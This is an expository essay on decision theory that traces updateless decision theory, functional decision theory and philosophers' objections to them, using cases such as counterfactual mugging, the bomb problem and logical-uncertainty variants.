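In February 2010, Dai described a game in which choosing one output at a time can fail. The predictor has copied you and numbered the copies 1 and 2. Each copy chooses option A or option B, and they cannot talk. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose alike.

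Your number is 1. Under the 2009 rule, you ask what choosing A would imply about the other copy's choice. There are two simple possibilities.

Suppose your choosing A implies that copy 2 chooses A. By symmetry, your choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B. Both options are then worth nothing, even though the game can be won.

Suppose instead that your choosing A implies that copy 2 chooses B, and your choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses A. Both options are then worth $10, so you might as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons the same way, breaks the tie the same way and also chooses A, so you both get nothing.

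This is the game with the left and right buttons again, and the solution is the one that worked when the rooms were different colours. Each copy puts its number aside, compares complete strategies and only then looks up its own number:

| Strategy | Copy 1 chooses | Copy 2 chooses | Each gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | $0 |
| 2 | B | B | $0 |
| 3 | A | B | $10 |
| 4 | B | A | $10 |

Strategies 3 and 4 are tied, but the tie does no harm now. If both copies take the first of the best strategies on the list, they both choose strategy 3, so copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B. This works as long as they have the same program and preferences and go through the list in the same order. Dai suspected that TDT had the same fault as his own rule, though he didn't know the theory well enough to be sure.

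The corrected theory is UDT 1.1, and the 2009 version is now known as UDT 1.0. Using the notation of the earlier theories, with *f* for a strategy, we can set them beside EDT:

EDT: choose the act *a* with the highest Σ u(*o*) · P(*o* | *a*, X)

UDT 1.0: choose the act *a* with the highest Σ u(*o*) · P(*o* | S returns *a* on X)

UDT 1.1: choose the strategy *f* with the highest Σ u(*o*) · P(*o* | S follows *f*), then perform *f*(X)

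EDT conditions on both the agent's observation and its act. UDT 1.0 conditions only on the act, and UDT 1.1 replaces the act with a strategy. Meacham's cohesive decision theory, from the same year, ranks strategies in much the same way, by their initial expected utility.

One participant in the discussion considered whether better beliefs could save the original rule. If each copy must be certain, and correct, about the other's response to each of its own options, the only beliefs left are ones that lead the copies to win. For instance, copy 1 may believe that copy 2 will choose B whatever copy 1 does, while copy 2 believes that copy 1 will choose A. Nesov objected that this builds the answer into the beliefs. The same beliefs with A and B swapped would work just as well, and the participant had given no general method by which both copies would arrive at the same pair.

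The problem also arises without ties, as another example from *updateless decision theory* shows. You see the result of a coin toss and choose between $10 and $20. The experimenter also simulates what you would have said if the coin had landed the other way, and you get nothing if the two answers differ. Suppose you think your counterfactual twin will say "$10" with probability *m*, whatever you say. Then asking for $10 is worth 10*m* and asking for $20 is worth 20(1 − *m*), so you ask for $10 if *m* is above two thirds. Your twin, who believes the same about you, also asks for $10, so your expectation turns out to be correct. An agent who compares strategies asks for $20 whichever way the coin lands.

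### Dropping what the others don't know

UDT 1.1 seems to bring back the privileged position that Yudkowsky wanted to avoid. A comment from 2012, apparently by Nesov, explains why it need not. The comment stands under Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, a post about two agents with rival goals who might have made a bargain before learning a digit of pi. (A follow-up post of 28 March 2012 mentions that Nesov had an idea about the problem which its writer could not yet follow, which fits both the author and the date.) The commenter tells the history of the subject as three ways of getting agents to act together:

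| | When they choose | Whose acts the choice coordinates | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precommitment | Before the problem arises | One agent's later selves | An early enough moment and a plan for everything |
| TDT | When they face the problem | Instances in worlds that observation still allows | The same relevant knowledge |
| UDT | When they face the problem | Instances in any of the worlds concerned | Some common knowledge to choose from |

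The woman who heard "tails" and her counterpart who heard "heads" are in mutually exclusive worlds, so TDT cannot group them together.

In the commenter's account, UDT brings them together like this:

1. Each agent sets aside whatever it knows that the others don't.
2. Each works out the best strategy from what remains. They start from the same knowledge and reason in the same way, so they arrive at the same strategy.
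3. Each takes back the knowledge it had set aside, and does what the strategy prescribes for an agent who knows that.

In the mugging, the two women both know the rules, the sums of money, that the predictor is honest and that the coin is fair. They differ only over how it landed, and each needs to set aside only that one bit of information to see that a strategy of paying on tails is worth $4,950 more than one of refusing. The woman who heard "tails" then follows that strategy and hands over $100. The numbered copies also each set aside one bit, their number.

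In the most general case, which goes beyond what counterfactual mugging requires, all updateless agents would coordinate at once. They would use only what each could work out by pure reasoning to choose one strategy that assigns every agent a move based on what that agent has seen.

The commenter stresses that this differs from imagining an earlier agreement. Precommitment requires a past moment when the agents, or some common ancestor, could have made the plan, but agents can coordinate now using only the knowledge they currently share. Nesov's victim never had such a moment, but she and her counterpart still share enough knowledge to choose a strategy.

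The shared knowledge can also include facts that nobody knew in time to precommit. Suppose that after the toss, the predictor announces in both worlds that it has cut the prize from $10,000 to $50. Someone who had bound herself to pay would still have to pay, unless she had thought to include an exception for such a cut. Two women who coordinate after the announcement both know about the cut, so they value paying at 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 100, or −$25, and refuse. When another participant summed up the theory as always doing what you would have precommitted to, the commenter called that a dangerous way to put it, because coordination can use more knowledge than an earlier commitment could.

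This shows how the mugged woman could decide jointly with her counterpart, but it is less clear that it gives her a reason to. The twins in the prisoner's dilemma both gain by cooperating, while the woman who heard "tails" only loses. A timeless agent could follow the first two steps, then take into account again that the coin landed tails, and decline to carry out a strategy whose benefits all lie in a world that isn't real. The third step requires her to act on the strategy anyway.

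In Dai's theory the reason lies in her preferences, since the weights she gives to the possible worlds never change. People who discussed UDT understood this in different ways. She may think the heads world is as real as her own, or she may think it unreal and still care what happens there. Or she may care only about performing the act that a fixed formula ranks highest, as some people keep a promise without asking what good it will do. Someone who wants only money she can actually receive has none of these motives, and the three steps don't give her one.

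### Whom to coordinate with, and from where

Copies of one agent want the same things, but most agents don't. After correcting his rule, Dai raised the case of two agents who are identical except in what they want. Call them Ruth and Tom again. They choose between C and D without randomising, with Ruth's payoff first:

| | Tom chooses C | Tom chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth chooses C | 0, 0 | 4, 5 |
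| Ruth chooses D | 5, 4 | 0, 0 |

Ruth and Tom should clearly choose differently, but they disagree about who should get the 5. If both ignore which of them they are and count the two payoffs on one scale, each good outcome is worth 4.5, so the two outcomes are tied. The numbered copies could break their tie by taking the first strategy on the list, since neither cared which it was. Ruth and Tom do care, so they would disagree about the order of the list. Dai could see no principled way to decide. He noted that reasoning about correlated choices had failed even for two copies with a common goal, and suspected that agents with different goals would first need a fair way to merge their preferences.

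Later work has treated this as a separate problem. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) considers similar agents with different values who live in parts of a large universe that cannot influence one another. Each agent's cooperation is evidence that the others will cooperate too, so all of them can gain. Their similar reasoning gives them a motive to cooperate, but it does not determine which compromise they would all settle on. Because they are also uncertain about one another's values and circumstances, Treutlein models the situation as a bargaining problem with incomplete information.

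The number of strategies is another obstacle. The numbered copies have four to compare, because there are two possible inputs and two options for each. With *k* possible inputs and two options for each, there are 2 to the power *k* strategies. A plan that covers twenty yes-or-no facts has 1,048,576 entries, as it did for precommitment, and the number of different plans of that length has more than 315,000 digits. Dai described his algorithm as a brute-force search only for simplicity, and expected a real program to use a cleverer method. But shortcuts bring back Kollin's difficulty, because two instances with different amounts of computing time may settle on different strategies and fail to coordinate.

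Setting aside only one bit, the result of the toss, keeps the calculation small, but someone has to decide that one bit is the right amount. The second predictor gives $10,000 to people who would refuse to pay Nesov's. If the mugged woman sets aside only the result of the toss, she pays, however common such predictors are. If she also sets aside which predictor approached her, she has to coordinate with versions of herself who meet the second one, and she pays only if the chance of meeting it is below about 33%. The commenter's three steps work for either group of versions of herself, but they don't determine which group she belongs to.

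For an artificial agent, the natural source of a common viewpoint is whoever wrote it. One participant in the discussion of *Towards a New Decision Theory* proposed that S should do whatever its creator would want, which another participant called "pass the buck" decision theory. Given input X, S would work out what output its creator would have listed for X if the creator had unlimited time to write a complete table of inputs and outputs. This program pays in the mugging, since its creator would have wanted that before the toss. But suppose two people who would defect against each other each write such a program. If the programs play a single prisoner's dilemma without access to each other's code, both defect.

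The creator's viewpoint also depends on when the creator wrote the program. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* describes the agent's prior as its creator's arbitrary degrees of caring about different possible worlds, and a commenter there adds that when someone fixes them is arbitrary too. Two updateless agents might fail to coordinate only because their designers finished them on different days.

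## Functional decision theory and the objections of philosophers

Most of the argument over TDT and UDT took place in blog posts and comments. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley organisation where Yudkowsky works, later rewrote the ideas as papers that academic philosophers could assess. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) split UDT into two parts. The first is to rank whole strategies instead of single acts, and the second is to ask what would happen if the agent's computation had a different output, which they call a logical counterfactual. They wanted an exact account of a good decision because capable AI systems may face situations their programmers never imagined.

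Two blackmail cases show why an agent might need both. In one, an AI system has grown rich by trading shares. A blackmailer who has read its source code and can predict it perfectly has a computer virus that would cost each of them $150 million. Once he releases the virus, the system can stop it only by paying him $100 million, and he releases it only if he is sure that the system will pay. A causal agent would rather lose $100 million than $150 million, so it pays, and he can safely release the virus. A causal agent that ranks strategies does better, because he never releases the virus if its strategy is to refuse.

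Now suppose the blackmailer works from an old copy of the code, which he stole before the system could change its strategy. Any strategy the system adopts now can't affect that copy, so a causal agent pays even if it ranks strategies. To refuse, it has to suppose that its computation outputs "refuse" wherever anyone runs it, including in the blackmailer's forecast.

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, made the same separation in a more systematic way. Their graphs give the agent's strategy a node of its own. An agent can condition on a node or perform surgery on it, the surgery can follow physical or logical connections, and the node can be the act or the strategy. That makes six theories:

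| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Logical surgery on acts | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| EDT with strategies | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| CDT with strategies | One box | One box | Defect |
| Logical surgery on strategies | One box | One box | Cooperate |

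The last row describes functional decision theory (FDT). TDT does not quite fit the third row, because a timeless agent recalculates whatever depends on her own output and so leaves the thousand in the transparent boxes.

### The formula

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, put the ingredients into one rule. Let *x* be what the agent has observed, and let F be the function she computes to reach her decisions. The three theories tell her to choose the act *a* with the highest value of

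EDT: Σ u(*o*) · P(*o* | *a*, *x*)

CDT: Σ u(*o*) · P(*o* | do(*a*), *x*)

FDT: Σ u(*o*) · P(*o* | do(F(*x*) = *a*))

FDT takes its graph and its surgery on a logical node from TDT, and its treatment of evidence from UDT. In the first two formulas the agent conditions on *x*, whereas in the third *x* only determines which node she sets. If she sees a full box she sets F(full), and if she sees an empty one she sets F(empty). Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that chooses a whole strategy, as UDT 1.1 does, but they leave it out for simplicity because, as far as they can tell, it matters only when there are several agents. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) describes the rule as choosing the output that has the best effects across all instances of the agent's algorithm.

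Take the transparent boxes with a predictor that is right 99% of the time. The chooser sees the million. Let *r* be the probability that she would have taken both boxes if box B had been empty. Then

Leave the thousand: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000*r* = 990,000 + 10*r*

Take both: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000*r* = 10,010 + 990*r*

The second line gives a 99% chance to an empty box, even though she is looking at a full one. She leaves the thousand.

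Yudkowsky and Soares also use the theory to argue against its rivals. In one case, a homeowner hears a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. A predictor who knows whether it is true sends her a letter asking for $1,000, but only if exactly one of two things holds: the house is sound and she will pay, or it has termites and she will refuse. The letter explains all this. Given the letter, paying is proof that the house is sound, so an evidential agent pays. The tickle defence doesn't help, because she pays even with perfect self-knowledge. But paying doesn't remove termites, and causal and functional agents refuse. If *h* is the chance of termites, people who would pay lose 1,000,000*h* + 1,000(1 − *h*) on average, while people who would refuse lose only 1,000,000*h*.

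The other case gave its name to Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), the paper that brought FDT into The Journal of Philosophy. Death has filled in his appointment book by perfectly predicting where everyone will be. He meets a man in Damascus and says he will come for him tomorrow. The man can stay where he is or flee to Aleppo at a cost of $1,000, and he values survival at $1,000,000. A causal agent cannot settle on either choice. If he expects to stay, he thinks Death will be in Damascus, so he wants to flee, and if he expects to flee, he wants to stay. A functional agent supposes that the book matches whatever he decides, so he stays and saves the $1,000.

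Yudkowsky and Soares then offer the man, for $1, a coin whose tosses Death can't predict. Using it would give him an even chance of survival. A causal agent knows that Death will find him wherever he goes, but when he compares his options, he treats Death's location as independent of his choice. He calculates as if he already had at least an even chance of survival, so he won't pay for the coin. Yudkowsky and Soares call this refusal wildly irrational. Schwarz replies that most causal theorists would not agree that their theory goes wrong in the familiar cases of this kind.

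### Blackmail and the bomb

Schwarz had refereed *Functional Decision Theory* for a philosophy journal, which rejected it. In 2018 he published parts of his report, with further comments, as *On Functional Decision Theory*. He says he faulted the paper mostly for its unclear and inaccurate presentation, not because he disliked its conclusion, though he also thinks the theory is wrong.

In one of Schwarz's examples, a blackmailer will ruin you unless you pay him $1. He is extremely good, though not infallible, at spotting people who would refuse, and you will never be in a similar position again. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. FDT recommends refusing, because people who would refuse rarely receive such threats. Schwarz considers this irrelevant, since you have already been threatened and can no longer choose to avoid it.

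Yudkowsky and Soares accept consequences of this kind. In one of their cases, a blackmailer demands $1,000 to stop a program that will do $1,000,000 of damage, and mistakenly threatens 0.09% of the people who would refuse. A policy of refusing costs $900 on average, less than the $1,000 it costs to pay. An agent who follows functional decision theory therefore refuses even after being threatened, knowing that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that she will lose the million. She would pay if the error rate were above 0.1%.

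The philosopher William MacAskill described a case with much higher stakes in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). You face two open boxes and must take one. Left contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take that box. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb in Left if it predicted that you would take Right. Otherwise it put nothing in Left. The predictor is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. You find a note from the predictor saying that it predicted you would take Right and so put the bomb in Left. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your actions again.

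CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100, while FDT recommends Left. Suppose burning to death is as bad as losing *L* dollars. If your function outputs "Left", the predictor has almost certainly foreseen it and planted no bomb, so your expected loss is *L* divided by 10²⁴. If it outputs "Right", your expected loss is almost $100. Left is therefore better unless *L* is above 10²⁶. TDT gives the same answer, because whether there is a bomb depends on a forecast that depends on your computation.

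MacAskill concludes that FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: if you are certain what state the world is in and what each act would bring you, you should choose the act that brings you the most.

Several forum posts defend FDT, including *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* and *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*. The natural defence is to count everyone who meets the predictor. Of a trillion trillion people who would take Left, about one burns and the others keep their $100, while nearly everyone who would take Right pays it. In the version of the problem in *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, the predictor forecasts what you would do on seeing a bomb in Left. If it never failed, nobody who would take Left could see one there. The case against FDT therefore depends on the one failure in a trillion trillion,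 and a defender can say that an agent should weigh that failure by its tiny probability.

Guaranteed Payoffs implies that the woman in the counterfactual mugging should keep her $100, although people who would pay do better on average. Causal theorists will not see this as a drawback, because they also consider one-boxing irrational even though one-boxers do better on average.

Another reply came from a LessWrong comment that a reader mentioned to Schwarz. It argued that the person receiving the threat could be a hypothetical version of you, existing only in the blackmailer's forecast, and that your decision determines whether you are real or hypothetical. Schwarz answered that he was sure he was real and that nothing he did could make him merely hypothetical.

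The bomb case weakens one way of arguing for FDT, though it does not expose a contradiction in the theory. Supporters often begin with Parfit's hitchhiker, where paying the driver seems right to many people, and ask them to accept the theory that explains why. Far fewer people will want a theory on which they should take the box with the bomb.

### What does it mean for a theory to do best?

Yudkowsky and Soares want FDT to be judged by its results rather than by intuitions. They write that it appears to do better than CDT and EDT in every fair problem, meaning one where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in that problem. They knew of no intuitively fair problem where FDT lost, but they admit they have no formal definition of fairness. If someone copies an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does, the FDT agent always loses and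 other agents may win. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this problem unfair to the FDT agent, but can't say in general how to turn it into an equally unfair problem for another agent.

Schwarz argues that the result depends on whom we compare. Among people who have received the $1 threat, those who pay do far better than those who refuse, but across the whole population, those who would refuse may do better because they receive fewer threats. He thinks the more suitable test is how well a theory does across many decision problems, however the agent came to face them, though he admits he can't prove this. He also doubts that the definition of fairness is neutral. A causal theorist can call Newcomb's problem unfair because the payoff depends on what is in the box, which the chooser can't control.

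Schwarz describes a case where he thinks functional agents do worse by any reasonable measure. A man is deciding whether to have children. He is certain that they would make his life miserable, though he would still rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he would quite possibly never have been born, so under FDT he should have them. A causal agent remains childless and has a better life. One reader objected that the father's decision needs the same explanation, and so does the grandfather's, so a family of perfect functional agents could never have started. Schwarz replied that in his case the father's choice is only likely to match the son's.

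He adds that agents can also be made to cooperate with their twins by changing what they want. Suppose each twin values the other's payoff as much as her own. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating gives a total of 6 against a cooperator and 5 against a defector, while defecting gives 5 and 2, so a causal agent with these values cooperates. Likewise, an agent proud enough to prefer ruin to paying will attract few blackmailers. Neither trait would make a causal agent take one box in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such situations practically never arise.

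MacAskill asks whether it is acts, agents, or decision procedures that are supposed to do best. A chess player wins by checkmating the opponent, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will lose to one who follows sensible rules about openings and the value of pieces. Similarly, a theory may correctly identify which acts are right without being a good guide to follow. Even if agents who follow functional decision theory got the most utility over their lives, this might show only that it is good to be such an agent.

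Yudkowsky and Soares find that separation strange. Everyone agrees, they say, that it would be great news for parents to hear that a daughter they love follows FDT. They ask how the correct theory could then be a different one, which the parents would do well to keep from her. A causal theorist can accept this oddity, just as she already accepts that it is good news to be a one-boxer even though two-boxing is rational.

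### Supposing that a function had another output

So far the dispute has assumed that we know what FDT recommends. Its formula uses the probability that an outcome would occur if F(*x*) were *a*. But F is a fixed function. If it outputs "one box" for a given input, it does so in every possible world, just as 6,288 + 1,048 is 7,336 in all of them. Philosophers call a statement about what would follow from something impossible, such as F giving a different output for that input, a *counterpossible*, and there is no accepted way to assign these statements the probabilities FDT requires.

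Yudkowsky and Soares first write the formula for functional decision theory with an operator that makes a logical sentence true, but they concede that it isn't clear how to define such an operator. Their final formula uses ordinary surgery on a graph instead, and somebody has to supply a graph that already shows what depends on the function's output. They call discovering such dependences perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

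People often reason about impossible things without much trouble. Soares and Fallenstein point out in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* that we can imagine how internet encryption would fail if P equalled NP (roughly, if every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly could also be solved quickly). That thought would still seem to make sense if someone proved that P does not equal NP.

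Formal logic, however, lets us derive anything from a falsehood. Their example is a program that always outputs "Low". The possible outputs are High, Med and Low, with payoffs of 3, 2 and 1. To find the best output, we start with the highest payoff and look for a proof that some output leads to it. Suppose we try Med before High.

1. The code shows that the program outputs Low.
2. Therefore it does not output Med.
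3. Therefore either it does not output Med or the payoff is 3.
4. In formal logic, that is all it means to say "if it outputs Med, the payoff is 3".

We have our proof, so we name Med as the best output, although High yields more. We could have proved in the same way that Med yields 1, or a billion. Logicians call this the principle of explosion.

The search for proofs was the more developed of Soares and Fallenstein's two attempts to make logical counterfactuals precise. It works well for the twins. It first tries a payoff of 5 and finds no proof that either act leads to it. It then tries 3 and finds a proof that cooperating leads to it, so it picks cooperation. Nobody has to specify where the procedure's copies are, because the proof accounts for them.

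The procedure can also avoid the problem of explosion when it reasons about itself. Suppose it could prove that it would never choose a certain act. By explosion, it could then prove that this act led to the highest payoff. It would have to choose either that act, contradicting the first proof, or another act it had proved to be just as good. So a false proof can't lead it to choose a lower payoff, as it can with the program that outputs "Low".

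But the procedure needs unlimited computing power to determine whether a proof exists. It also looks for acts with a definite payoff, so it has no answer when the payoff depends on chance. Replacing proof with conditional probability would bring back a difficulty with EDT, because any output that the function certainly doesn't have has a probability of zero, and ordinary probabilities conditional on that output are undefined. The procedure also doesn't always do well when it finds proofs. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Vladimir Slepnev, two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. A person who knows only that her opponent is an excellent predictor writes 9, and the procedure, predicting this, writes 1.

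Their other attempt was to put logical connections into a causal graph, as TDT does. This leaves Altair's problem of recognising the same calculation in two machines, which is harder if somebody has disguised one of the programs. Finding exact copies would also not be enough. An opponent might do what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 2.4 and defecting 1.8, but the agent can calculate this only if her graph has an arrow from her node to an opponent who isn't a copy. Soares and Fallenstein knew of no general rule for drawing such arrows, or for how a change in one computation should affect others that only resemble it.

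Schwarz doubts that an agent could suppose a false output and keep ordinary probabilities. She would presumably stay certain of the basic laws of arithmetic, which entail that the output is false, so coherence would require her to be certain that it is false. He also asks how much else about the function may change. If we suppose that F gives a different answer in Newcomb's problem, it is unclear whether it still gives its usual answer in the twin dilemma. If it doesn't, FDT might recommend an act in one problem because of what a different act would achieve in another.

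### The same computation

Even a complete theory of impossible suppositions would leave open which physical things run the agent's function. MacAskill argues that there is often no fact about this. He describes a foreign calculator that works like ours but shows a minus sign where ours shows none, and none where ours shows one. It may compute the negative of each answer, or people in that country may write negative numbers without a sign and positive numbers with one, in which case it computes exactly what ours does. Its physical behavior is the same on either interpretation. If the predictor is such a device, whether it runs the agent's algorithm depends on how we interpret its output, and so does FDT's advice.

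A defender can answer that nothing important depends on the word "same". You can still predict one display from the other, and the graph can have a single node for the sum with a suitable arrow to each. The agent needs a reliable translation between the two outputs, even if their symbols differ. But MacAskill adds that, on most accounts of computation, a physical process runs a great many algorithms at once. If part of the US economy happened to have the same structure as your decision procedure, then supposing a different output would mean supposing a different economy. The defender needs a reason to ignore that match while keeping the match with the predictor.

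Most ways of predicting people also don't involve anything like their algorithms. In another of MacAskill's examples, Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and the predictor looks only at nationality. FDT seems to treat this as a mere correlation, like the one between gum and abscesses, and so recommends taking both boxes. The decision theorist Abram Demski has suggested, MacAskill reports, that FDT's supporters could accept this result. MacAskill thinks they would then lose much of their original motivation for the theory, because the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor made its forecast.

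He also imagines a lesion that gradually becomes more complicated until it is a predictor. At some point FDT must switch from taking two boxes to taking one, and it would be odd if a tiny physical change made such a difference. This objection seems weaker, because an agent who is unsure whether the process depends on her function can assign that a probability and take one box if it is above one in a thousand, as Andy does. But this reply assumes that there is a fact about whether the process depends on her function, which the calculator example gives reason to doubt.

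*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* treats the dependence between agent and predictor as an assumption of Newcomb's problem, from which one-boxing follows. This is fair in a puzzle, where the author can stipulate what depends on what, but it doesn't help an agent who has met a predictor and has to find out whether the dependence exists.

### Can the gap be closed?

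MacDermott and colleagues compare what an agent would have to learn to use each theory. For EDT, she can watch similar agents face the problem and record what they do and what they receive. For CDT, she can in principle run an experiment that assigns acts to such agents at random, provided the predictor can't foresee the assignment. For FDT, she needs to know what would happen if every instance of a function had a different output. They conclude that FDT has an "epistemic problem", because nobody can yet say, even in principle, how she could find this out.

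They suggest that EDT with strategies is probably an adequate substitute. It uses only observable correlations, and it seems to disagree with FDT only in problems that philosophers already suspect are badly defined, such as a version of the chewing-gum problem with smoking. It also handles the termite letter, because an agent who assesses the strategy of paying without taking the letter into account finds no evidence about termites in it, and so refuses to pay. Their suggestion is close to Kollin's advice to use conditional probability for agents who are similar but not identical.

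Another approach is to define FDT exactly by taking the missing answers as given. The definition starts with the probabilities of everything that would happen if the function followed each strategy, and the agent picks the strategy with the highest expected utility. This shows what is unusual about some problems. Normally, two strategies that prescribe the same acts throughout some course of events give it the same probability, but with transparent boxes they may not. Suppose one strategy is to leave the thousand if box B is full and take it if box B is empty, and another is to take both boxes whatever they contain. Finding box B empty and taking the thousand fits both strategies, but its probability is 1% under the first and 99% under the second. The definition allows exact comparisons between theories, but it does not explain where the probabilities come from.

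Kocurek argues in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that most people could follow FDT without supposing anything impossible. The phrase "my decision algorithm" can refer to one particular function, or to whichever function I turn out to use. A particular function can't have a different output, but I might have used a different function, so on the second reading my algorithm could have recommended something else. Most people don't know which function describes their decisions, and Kocurek thinks the second reading suits them better. On that reading, FDT still recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem and staying in Damascus. Schwarz had similarly suggested that an agent could suppose she is the kind of person who chooses a certain act.

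The difficulty returns for an agent who knows exactly which function she uses and holds that knowledge fixed. An AI that can read its own source code may be such an agent, and MIRI developed the theory with AIs like this in mind. For these cases, Kocurek proposes treating an impossible supposition as a change in what the agent's words mean. Someone who supposes that a contradiction is true can be using "not" in an unusual way, and a theorist who keeps the ordinary meaning can still describe her with coherent probabilities. This answers Schwarz's worry about coherence, but it does not specify which of the many possible reinterpretations the agent should use when working out what a predictor would have done.

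Kocurek favours CDT, but he considers the problem solvable and leaves open which solution is best. Others are more critical. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, an essay by a writer sympathetic to the rationalist community around LessWrong, reports that nearly all philosophers who share this sympathy complain about the community's philosophical errors, especially in decision theory.

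## When the deciding fact is mathematical: how much should an agent ignore?

Under updateless decision theory, the woman who heard "tails" can coordinate with a counterpart who heard "heads" because each sets aside the one fact the other doesn't know. Nesov, who devised the counterfactual mugging, later proposed a version in which the deciding fact is a digit of pi. Both women can calculate that digit, so it is part of what they share and they have no reason under this method to set it aside. But a woman who hasn't calculated it would still want to be someone who pays.

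### A digit of pi in place of the coin

An unknown digit of pi can substitute for a coin toss. In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, Yuan (2016) gives each possible value of the 10¹⁰⁰th digit a probability of about one tenth, although mathematicians had not proved that the digits of pi are evenly spread.

In Nesov's version, the predictor announces that it has just calculated the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. The digit is 8, which is even, so the predictor asks the woman for $100. If the digit had been odd, the predictor would have given her $10,000, provided it expected her to pay on an even digit. Before she knows the digit, she thinks odd and even equally likely, so a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950, as with the coin.

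Participants in the discussion of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* disagreed about whether the change matters. One imagined a safe that opens only for someone who has solved a certain mathematical problem. A person who can't solve it doesn't know what is in the safe, and her ignorance of the contents feels exactly like her ignorance of the solution, so it would be odd to treat the two differently.

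Another participant thought the coin and the digit were different cases. A woman who hears "tails" learns which of two possible worlds she is in, and an updateless agent can go on caring about both. But if she calculates that the digit is 8, she learns that a world where it was odd was never possible, so paying for the sake of a counterpart in that world seems like paying to help someone who lives where 2 + 2 = 5.

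It is also hard to say what probabilities she should keep, since coherence requires anyone who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic to be certain of the digit too. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) describes an attempt to relax this demand. The method gives every complete set of mathematical statements a "quality", the probability that the set satisfies a randomly selected consistency requirement. Consistent sets score 1, and a single statement gets the score of the best set that contains it. The method had difficulty with the mugging, where the predictor also has to evaluate statements such as "if this digit were different, she would pay".

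### What would she do if 5 were even?

The 10,001st decimal digit of pi is 5, which is odd. Suppose the predictor uses this digit instead of a coin, and owes the woman $10,000 if she would have paid had the digit been even. With a coin, the predictor could find out whether she would have paid by running her decision procedure on the input "tails". But she can check the digit herself. A participant in the same discussion argued that the question of what she would do after verifying that the digit is even has no answer, because checking would show her that it is odd.

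Nesov's solution was for the predictor to edit a copy of her program. The predictor finds the step that calculates whether the digit is odd or even, replaces the result with "even", and runs the rest. Dai noticed that this gives her an ordinary reason to pay. When her own calculation yields "even", she can't tell whether the digit really is even or she is the edited copy, so she should act as if she didn't know whether it is even. But the predictor has to change everything in her program that bears on the digit. If it misses another way she can work out the answer, the copy will notice a contradiction. Nobody has a general method for finding all the places to edit.

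Another proposal was for the predictor to compare two proofs, one that she would pay if the digit were even and one that she would refuse, and go by the shorter. Both proofs exist because anything follows from the false statement that the digit is even. If her program contains the plain instruction to pay on an even digit, the proof that she would pay takes a few lines, while the proof that she would refuse may have to go through the whole calculation of pi.

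A critic asked what happens if the digit has an unexpectedly short proof. The agent might then be unable to arrange a shorter proof that she pays, and it is hard to see why she should lose $10,000 for that. The reply was that a mathematical fact may work as a coin only if it is harder to prove than simple facts about the agent. Nobody would have precommitted to pay on the condition that 1 = 1, because anyone could see beforehand that they would lose. This suggests one limit on what an agent should ignore, though that limit depends on how much she could work out when she would have precommitted.

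### Paperclips and staples

Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012) has much higher stakes and a second agent. One agent wants only paperclips and the other only staples. The predictor calculates the millionth digit of pi and finds it is odd, so it gives the paperclip agent control of a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If the digit had been even, it would have given the staple agent control of a universe that could produce either 10¹⁰ staples or 10²⁰ paperclips.

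The paperclip agent checks the calculation and gets the same result. The staple agent then asks for control of the universe, on the grounds that both of them would have agreed to such an exchange before they knew the digit. At that point, the paperclip agent would have expected the following numbers of paperclips:

| | Staple agent would give up control | Staple agent would keep control |
|---|---|---|
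| Paperclip agent would give up control | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 0 |
| Paperclip agent would keep control | 5 × 10¹⁹ + 5 × 10⁹ | 5 × 10⁹ |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation is worth ten billion times as much as mutual defection. But once the paperclip agent knows it has won, it gets no paperclips if it gives up control and 10¹⁰ if it keeps control.

Nesov first answered that the paperclip agent should "take the whole pie". He applied the method in which agents choose a joint strategy based on what they both know. Both agents can know the digit, so they give no weight to a world in which it is even, and in the real world the staple agent has nothing to offer.

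Dai asked him to imagine an earlier moment, when the predictor has explained the game but not revealed the digit. The paperclip agent can't calculate the digit yet, but will be able to later. The predictor offers to replace the agent with one that would give up control. The replacement raises the expected number of paperclips from 5 × 10⁹ to 5 × 10¹⁹, so it seems the agent should accept. If so, agents that follow a theory telling them to keep control would want to abandon that theory.

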